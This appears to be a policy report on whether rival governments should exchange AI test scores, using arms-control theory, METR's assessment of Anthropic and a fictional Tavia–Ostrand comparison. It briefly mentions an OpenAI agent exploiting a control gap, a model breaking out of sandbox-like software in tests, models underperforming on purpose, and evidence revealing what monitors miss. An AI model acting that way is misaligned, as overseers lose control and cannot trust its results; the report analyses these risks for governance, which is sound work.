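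OpenAI resumed on 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such facts address loss of control much more directly than a score does, as would prompt notice of incidents, which Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange in the same month as the pause. But such disclosures are hard to verify from abroad, and OpenAI itself did not know about the gap until an agent had exploited it.

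### A general index as an early warning

Specific scores address each fear more directly than a general index does, but danger tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. If scores on most tests rise together, a jump in the index suggests that the model has also improved at things nobody has tested, including harmful ones. For example, no existing danger test caught the new failures of OpenAI's long-running model, but a reader would have learned from a sharp rise in time horizon that the model could work on a problem for much longer than its predecessors.

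An index can also give earlier warning than a count of completed network attacks, because general ability rises steadily before the first attack succeeds. Belfield explains that several governments already base their rules on a cruder measure, the computation used in training, because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. An index measures capability more directly than computation does, but it comes later, when there is already a model to steal.

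Barnett doubts that such warnings can be precise. Benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities, so it is hard to translate their results into a level of risk and harder still to draw red lines from them. Nobody knows which score would mean that a model could start a chain of AI-built successors, and governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed the point of no return. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause great harm, or if it could substantially help to build another model that would. An index of the model's current capabilities does not measure what it could do after someone modified it.

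This objection weakens the index more as reassurance than as an alarm. A rising index gives a neighbouring state reason to ask questions, even if it cannot show which danger is growing. Epoch's false alarms suggest, though, that many jumps would mean nothing. A flat index is weak grounds for relaxing, because safeguards may have lapsed, or someone may have built a specialised biological system that the index does not cover.

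A low index reassures other governments in one situation, when it places a country's best model level with one that the public has used for a year or more. They then know roughly how such a model behaves when ordinary people use it, and METR's 2025 assessment relied on the same kind of experience. The comparison is little help in judging models with unusual capability profiles, and no help in judging a model more capable than any on the market, which would worry a rival most.

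Barnett recommends that governments require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and that rivals exchange updates on their internal AI capabilities and the locations of large data centres. These exchanges would help each side judge whether the other was close to building a dangerous model. But because no measurement would identify the last safe moment to act, he advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a clearer signal.

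## What each score gives away

If rival governments updated one another on their unreleased AI models, as Barnett recommends, each would reveal information the other could use against it. Political scientists have studied the same problem in weapons inspections, and much of their analysis applies to test scores.

### Why states refuse inspections

Two states in an arms race could keep the same balance of power for less money if both held back. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, answer that a state could remove this fear by letting in the other side's inspectors. States often refuse because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

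An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The monitoring side must have a good enough chance of catching a cheat. It must also not learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman state the first requirement exactly for an agreement without inspections, in which the monitoring side has only its spies and satellites. Such an agreement can hold if

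δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to build the weapons succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what success would be worth to the cheating state, k is the cost of trying, and S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. As in Fearon's model, δ is the value of the next period compared with this one.

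Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, G is 4, k is 0.1 and S is 1. The right side is then 0.26, and the agreement holds only if τ is at least 21%. It fails if spies would notice cheating only 10% of the time. Inspections might raise the chance to 40%, which is more than enough. But if inspections also improved the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race by more than its share of the saving, the rival would break the agreement.

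Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's view, Iraq had no weapons programme to hide but believed the Americans would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the largest warships, which governments could track by espionage. Most Cold War agreements limited weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

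A state that declares its AI scores doesn't promise to limit anything, so a rival has no cheating to detect and needs only a number it can believe. The declaration must still not reveal too much, and the state gets less in return for what it reveals, because the rival hasn't promised any limits either. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring and warn that they may allow "unintended inferences about undisclosed information". Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. In AI the civilian side is a huge industry, so the same disclosure can expose both a state's military prospects and its companies' trade secrets.

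### The number, the test and the records

A state could disclose a test result in three layers, each giving away more than the last. The first is the number, such as an index value of 160 or a score of 58% on the virology questions. The second is the test that produced it, with its questions, scoring rules and supporting software. The third is the transcripts of what the model tried, how it reasoned and where it failed. A rival that has only the number must take it on trust. The test lets the rival judge what the number measures, and the transcripts let it check how hard the testers tried.

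A rival can learn a state's rank from its general capability index and, after a second declaration, how fast the state is progressing. It can then infer things the state never declared, such as how much the state's methods have improved. Suppose a state declares 150 one year and 165 the next. If the rival's analysts estimate from satellite images that extra chips account for nine of those 15 points, they can attribute the other six to better methods. The estimate would be rough, but it would still reveal something about methods, which AI companies guard most closely.

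Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its score is no secret. Such scores resemble the warships of the 1920s and 1930s in that governments could easily agree to exchange details of them, because each would learn little that it could not find out for itself. Sharing scores reveals more when the models are unreleased, and METR's work at Anthropic is the best public evidence of how much.

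### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were judging how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results, according to METR's account of its access, quoted by Mowshowitz. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For the unreleased models, it relied heavily on the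 company's own measurements.

In its assessment of 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

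Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the scores of Anthropic's older models understated their ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. The tests were increasingly saturated, and METR was unsure how well progress on well-specified tasks carried over to messier work.

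METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

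Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which appeared on the day of publication, left out some of the number's conditions. It described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR had compared the current pace with an average over 19 months, and only on well-specified tasks. A minister whose staff had read only the news would have received a slightly different claim.

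Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The material METR could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had received a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

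The company gave a competitive reason for the November redactions, describing them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given two reasons for withholding some safety evidence: malicious actors could use some of it, and some, such as information about compute or training, was commercially sensitive.

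A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and added, "This is a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

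Byrne's distinction works well for a parliament, which has no AI laboratory of its own, but it would help much less between the United States and China. Each has companies that would benefit from the redacted material and a government with strong reasons to share it with them. A confidential declaration between the two countries could keep information from the public and from terrorists, but not from the competitors Anthropic is worried about.

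### What outsiders inferred from the published figures

The published figures were enough for a group of forecasters to revise its view of the next two years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's figures, which put the pace of progress at double and attributed 80% of that doubling to AI. It estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

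Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of the forecasters had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterward, all of them expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they named METR's work as the biggest reason for the change. A foreign ministry's analysts could have done the same calculation. A state that declared the pace of its unreleased models would therefore reveal a rough timetable as well as its rank, and a declining rival might see that as a reason to act early.

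Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz explains that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and had otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic had concluded this itself in September, but the results of internal models made that view untenable.

Even the redactions were informative. METR had disclosed that its best evidence was missing, and Mowshowitz inferred that the full evidence made a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence did. A gap in a state's yearly declaration could have a similar effect. If a government reported on its unreleased models for three years and then stopped, its rivals would probably suspect a breakthrough. Each declaration therefore makes it harder for a state to stop without raising suspicion.

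Vague wording protects a secret better than a gap does, but it can mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read had a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could defend its wording because it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader could not have told whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2, and a rival would care most about that difference when the value was close to the limit.

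Secrecy may also fail against the most important rival. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. In that case the redactions would keep evidence from British MPs but not from Chinese intelligence. They would still slow down developers that have no spies, including Anthropic's American competitors, so Anthropic would still have that reason for them. But a government would have a weaker reason to refuse a declaration.

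### Who learns what from a danger score

A rival learns from a cyber score how exposed it is, and also where if the declaration breaks the score down by target. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a widely used browser and taken control of a hardened operating system, every government whose staff use such products had a reason to check them. A state that wanted to use the ability for attack would lose some surprise by declaring it, but one that only wanted to avoid disaster would lose little, since its own hospitals and banks probably use the same software. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that Mythos's unprecedented cyberattack ability heightened high-level concern in Washington as well as Beijing, though the model is American.

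The records of a cyber test reveal more than its score, because the transcript of a successful attack contains the attack. Irregular's finding that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges gives an intruder nothing to use, but the 86 transcripts might include working attacks on real products, and a state could safely share them only after the makers had fixed the flaws.

A biology score mainly helps would-be attackers, who learn from it which model to seek. It is of little use to a rival government with trained virologists. For models on sale, the risk is probably small at present, because developers already publish the scores and an attacker would still have to get past the safeguards. A high score for an open-weight model is worse, because there are no filters to stop the attacker, and a high score for an unreleased model shows a thief which weights to steal. An attack could harm any country,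 so a government that was careless with its declaration would bear only part of the harm. This is an argument for exchanging biology scores privately.

Publishing the test behind a danger score makes later high scores hard to interpret, because developers may train on the questions or the questions may enter the training data unnoticed. OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench. A developer can also use an automatically graded test to train a model in the skill it measures. A rival with a copy of AISI's simulated company network, for example, could train a model to become good at breaking into such networks. In biology, the answers themselves are sensitive. A question about a failed virus experiment, together with its correct answer, is laboratory advice, and a few hundred such pairs would be close to a handbook.

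This problem affects general indices less. Artificial Analysis can replace one spoiled test and keep the other eight, and many of the tests in an index are public anyway. Few danger tests are still hard enough, and new ones take a long time to build. Testers could hand over some tasks with each declaration and never use those again. A bank of 100 tasks would last for five declarations at 20 tasks each, unless the tasks became too easy for models before then.

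Autonomy tests produce the most sensitive records. Transcripts of a model repairing a company's training runs contain the company's training methods, and Anthropic's redactions covered closely related material. Transcripts of Astra's ten successful attempts to break out of software like OpenAI's own would help an attacker. A weaker developer could also train its own model to imitate a strong model's transcripts, whatever their subject. This technique, called distillation, needs many transcripts, so a handful from one test would not help much.

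Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, nevertheless argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra thinks nobody yet knows enough about the risk of losing control of AI for an auditor to simply certify a company as safe. Published evidence would let outside scientists join the argument and judge whether an evaluator did its work well. It would also let companies copy each other's precautions. Cotra says competitors learn about each other's work mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult.

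That last point could also be an argument against the proposal, since companies could learn to build stronger models from the same documents. The effect depends on the evidence, because a rival that copied another country's method of monitoring its AI would make both countries safer, while one that copied its training method would mainly gain strength. Evidence about monitoring also carries a risk, because it can show an intruder, or a model, what the monitors miss. Even METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which Cotra offers as a good example, did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

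Another way to limit the exposure is to let an evaluator see all three layers but publish only its conclusions and some of the evidence. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, on the principle that evaluators can report on what the company cannot publish. But an evaluator that holds such records becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

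Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. If companies can refuse a friendly government, a government that wanted to declare its companies' unreleased results to a rival would probably need a law to obtain them.

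### Why Beijing might hold back

Some former American officials value the AI talks with China as a source of information. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talking lets Washington see China's plans, successes and failures in AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

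Chu may have been appealing to Americans who were sceptical of the talks, but a Chinese official who read the remark in the South China Morning Post could conclude that Washington wanted the exchange partly to find weaknesses. Iraq's government suspected the same of inspections and refused access that might have helped prevent a war. Beijing would have particular reason to be wary of sharing records, which show failures in detail, and of any score that revealed a lag it had hidden.

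An index for unreleased models would also reveal more about China than about the United States if the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is right that security at American laboratories is weak, because Beijing could probably already learn much of what the American index would show. If China's best unreleased models were well ahead of its open ones, its declaration would alarm Washington, and if they were about equal, it would show that China had no stronger models in reserve.

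Either government would probably give away less by revealing the bare number from a danger test than by revealing the index of an unreleased model. A rival that sees a secret model's score on a set of hacking tasks learns about only one field, whereas a rising index lets it estimate the pace of the whole AI effort. The exception is a score for automating AI research, which reveals nearly as much as the index. If the rival asks for proof, however, the danger score gives away more. A government can support an index by letting the rival's testers put new questions to the model, most of them harmless, while the proof of a cyber or biology score consists largely of attacks and laboratory advice.

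## Four possible declarations by an imagined state, compared

A government that wanted to declare test scores would have to decide which ones to include. This section compares the options using two fictional countries, Tavia and Ostrand, and fictional scores. Tavia has three AI models that matter to its neighbours. Lark is a general model that the public can use, with safeguards. Fern is a specialised model that predicts how changes to a protein alter what it does, and only a few Tavian vaccine laboratories use it. Heron is a general model, stronger than Lark, that a Tavian company keeps for its own research. Ostrand, Tavia's rival, can test Lark like any other customer, but has no access to Fern and does not know that Heron exists.

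| | Lark (public) | Fern (biology) | Heron (unreleased) | Ostrand's best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 150 | none | 158 | 154 |
| 50% time horizon | 10 hours | none | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| Virology questions | 55% | none | 60% | 57% |
| Protein predictions (specialists score 50%) | 30% | 75% | 45% | 43% |
| Completed attacks on a simulated network | 2 of 10 | none | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
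| Research bugs fixed | 45% | none | 80% | 60% |

In both countries, the best models gain one index point a month and double their time horizon every four months. Heron is therefore four months ahead of Ostrand's best model and eight months ahead of Lark. The two governments have agreed on one capability threshold per field. All three Tavian models have reached the biology threshold, which covers help for both novices and specialists. Only Heron has reached the cyber threshold of five completed attacks out of ten, and no model has reached the autonomy threshold of 85% of research bugs.

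This comparison assumes, generously, that Ostrand can confirm every number it receives. If it couldn't, it would discount any low score, because Tavia could have told its models to underperform.

### What Ostrand learns from each filing

In an index filing, Tavia declares only Heron's index of 158 and its 40 hours. Ostrand had thought it was four months ahead because it compared its own index of 154 with Lark's 150, and it now finds that it is four months behind. Ostrand learns almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The filing omits Fern because specialised biological models have no general index, so Ostrand may conclude that Lark is the most dangerous biological system in Tavia.

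An index would be most useful if the two countries wanted to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Self-interest leads both to slow to a safe pace if the risk is high enough and to race if it is low, and in between either can happen. Slowing down is harder to sustain when a company's progress stays hidden until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

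Suppose safety research advances at a quarter of top speed. A state that cheats by racing while its rival keeps to that pace gains three-quarters of a month's lead every month. If it releases its models after eight months, as Tavia's company seems to, it will be six months ahead before anyone finds out. Declaring an index every three months would cut that lead to just over two months. A yearly declaration would achieve little, since the state could start racing the day after filing and release its model before the next declaration.

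Barnett's suggestion that rivals exchange updates on internal capabilities is the closest published proposal to an index filing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the related argument that evaluating another country's models could build trust that everyone is keeping an agreement to move slowly.

In a danger filing, Tavia declares the biology, cyber and autonomy scores of all three models but no index or time horizon. Ostrand learns that Fern outperforms specialists and can ask who has access to it. It also learns that an unreleased model can take over a company network, and can tell its banks and hospitals to prepare. The main attraction of this filing is that an official in Ostrand can act on each number. But Tavia has also shown thieves which two models to steal. It may expose more if it explains what the cyber score means for its own safety.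 *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that estimating that risk can require detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure.

Ostrand may also exaggerate the military gap, because nine completed attacks against three looks like a lead of years. If the simulated attack has 32 equally hard and independent steps, Heron succeeds at each step 99.7% of the time and Ostrand's model 96.3%, a difference that a lead of four months could easily produce.

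Something close to a danger filing has support in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, calls for rigorous tests of a model's most troubling capabilities before release, including writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge, and deception. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, kept not only by the developer. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society. Asia Society considers biological, radiological and nuclear risks perhaps the easiest subject for early exchanges with Beijing, since neither side wants third parties to gain such abilities. Cyber is more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American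 infrastructure, so a real danger filing might begin without the cyber scores.

In a threshold filing, Tavia declares Heron's index and time horizon and states that it has reached the biology and cyber thresholds but not the autonomy threshold. Ostrand learns as much about the overall lead as from an index filing, and it also gets a direct answer about each danger. But the filing again fails to reveal Fern, because Lark has already reached the biology threshold and Tavia's answer would be the same if Fern did not exist. Ostrand may also think automated AI research is far off, because a model that fixes 80% of the bugs gets the same "not reached" answer as one that fixes 20%.

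Yes-or-no statements are probably the easiest to verify, since an inspector has only one fact to establish. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives an example of a provable claim, that certain chips are running a specific model that "has passed certain evals". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad aims for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses verification by oversight, by proof and through infrastructure.

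The two sides would still need a common definition, which Washington might refuse to give. A June 2026 executive order set up a cyber ability test to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Asia Society explains that the test is classified because disclosing the threshold could reveal information about American cyber operations. If Washington told Beijing that a model had reached a secret threshold, Beijing would learn little except that American officials were concerned.

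In a full filing, Tavia declares every number in its three columns, so Ostrand can compare the scores with one another. If Tavia had declared an index of 158 and no completed attacks, Ostrand would have reason to suspect that a model had deliberately underperformed. Ostrand can also see Fern's scores and how close Heron is to the autonomy threshold.

But Tavia also reveals its timetable. Heron's score for fixing research bugs is 35 percentage points higher than Lark's, and the index shows that Heron is eight months ahead, so the score has risen by about 4.4 points a month. At that rate, a Tavian model will reach the threshold in little more than a month. Ostrand could not have worked this out from the danger scores alone, because they do not show how many months separate the two models.

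Ostrand's most likely mistake would be to assume that a long list is complete. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, gives a broader list of things a state might want to confirm, including how developers trained a system, which safety measures they applied, how people use it, how much computing power it has, and the results of tests for capabilities and tendencies. A full filing covers only the capability results.

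| Filing | Military balance | Catastrophic risk | What Tavia gives away | Likeliest wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ostrand thinks it leads by four months | Only what it can learn by testing Lark | Nothing | Tavia has no stronger model |
| Index and time horizon | Tavia leads by four months | Almost nothing | Heron's existence and, over time, Tavia's pace | Fern does not matter |
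| Danger scores | Tavia leads in hacking and automated research | Fern and Heron are both dangerous | Which models to steal | Tavia is years ahead in hacking |
| Index with thresholds | Tavia leads by four months and has a strong hacking model | Tavia has crossed two thresholds of three | The same as an index filing, plus two warnings | Automated research is far off |
| All scores | The fullest picture, without computing power | The fullest picture, without safeguards | All of the above and a timetable for automated research | Nothing important is missing |

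### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the danger tests saturate, so that a year later both countries' best models complete all ten attacks and get nearly the same marks on the virology questions. The danger filing is now the most misleading, because it suggests that the two countries are level and that neither model is improving much. The threshold filing still reads "reached", which is true but no longer distinguishes a moderately dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. With the full filing, Ostrand would see that the index had risen from 158 to 170 while the danger scores had stopped rising, and could guess that the tests were too easy.

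If Tavia removes the safeguards from Lark, the danger to Ostrand rises at once, but the scores might not change on any filing. The threshold filing would probably be the most misleading, because capability thresholds usually come with a promise of precautions and Ostrand would assume Tavia was keeping it. The danger filing could also mislead if Tavia's testers had used the public version and counted refusals as wrong answers. Removing the safeguards might then raise Lark's virology score from 20% to 55%, and Ostrand would think the model had become far more capable. Of the changes, the removal of safeguards is the easiest for Ostrand to discover, because it can buy access to Lark and try it.

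If Tavia doubled its computing power, it could run twice as many copies of Heron, but none of the declared numbers would change. An index filing would mislead Ostrand most, because Ostrand would be using the index as its measure of strength. If Tavia used the extra chips to train a much better model the next year, its index would leap, and Ostrand might wrongly attribute this to a breakthrough in research methods. None of the four filings would correct these errors. Tavia would also have to declare its data centres, as Barnett recommends.

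If the filing leaks, the danger scores would do the most damage, but the index is the most likely to mislead the public. Newspapers in Ostrand could report "158 to 154" as a defeat, and its government would come under pressure to race. The danger scores would alert criminals to Fern. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results can steer malicious or competing groups towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. Thurnherr advises the British and American institutes not to share results for unreleased models by default, even within a network of friendly governments, though sharing them with a single trusted ally might be useful, and to decide case by case for released models. If Tavia followed this advice, it would leave Heron out of every filing, and most of what remained would concern Lark, which Ostrand can already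 test.

### The case for declaring nothing

The best theoretical argument for silence is that two countries may behave worse once they learn how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and every unit of safety costs it a unit of performance. If it wins, the technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A state's chance of winning is

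e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here kᵢ is its own performance (its capability minus its safety level), kⱼ is its rival's performance, and m measures how decisive a small lead is.

Suppose Ostrand's capability is 0.1 below Tavia's, both start with a safety level of 0.9, and m is 10. Ostrand's chance of winning is 27%. If it alone cuts its safety level to 0.7, its chance rises to 73%, but the risk of disaster if it wins rises from 10% to 30%. If its capability were a full unit below Tavia's, its chance would stay under 0.1% even after the cut, so it would have little reason to take the risk. If m is 2 and the capability gap is 0.1, the same cut raises its chance only from 45% to 55%.

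A declared score can therefore calm a state that is far behind and alarm one that is close behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, on balance, the race is safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when they are private, except when small leads are highly decisive. The argument against declaring a score is thus strongest for governments that expect a slight lead in AI to be decisive, which are also the governments most eager to know their rivals' scores.

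The effect of a declaration also depends on how hostile the rival is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a less advanced state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology until it catches up. If Ostrand were such a state, a declaration showing Tavia still ahead might help keep it cautious. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies, so Tavia could not know what its declaration would do without judging how hostile Ostrand was.

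Exchanging scores would also be difficult in practice because neither Washington nor Beijing currently has an obvious body to produce them and answer questions about them. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that combines the expertise to test advanced models with the authority to act on the results. In the United States, CAISI has the expertise but is not a regulator, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order. China has no clearly empowered evaluator.

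States could start with measures that don't require scores. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures. The two governments agreed on another such measure, an incident channel, in September. Scher and colleagues would go much further by having inspectors monitor chips.

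If Tavia declares nothing, Ostrand will still believe that it is ahead and may stay relaxed for a while. But when Tavia releases Heron, Ostrand will learn that it was wrong and will have had no time to prepare.
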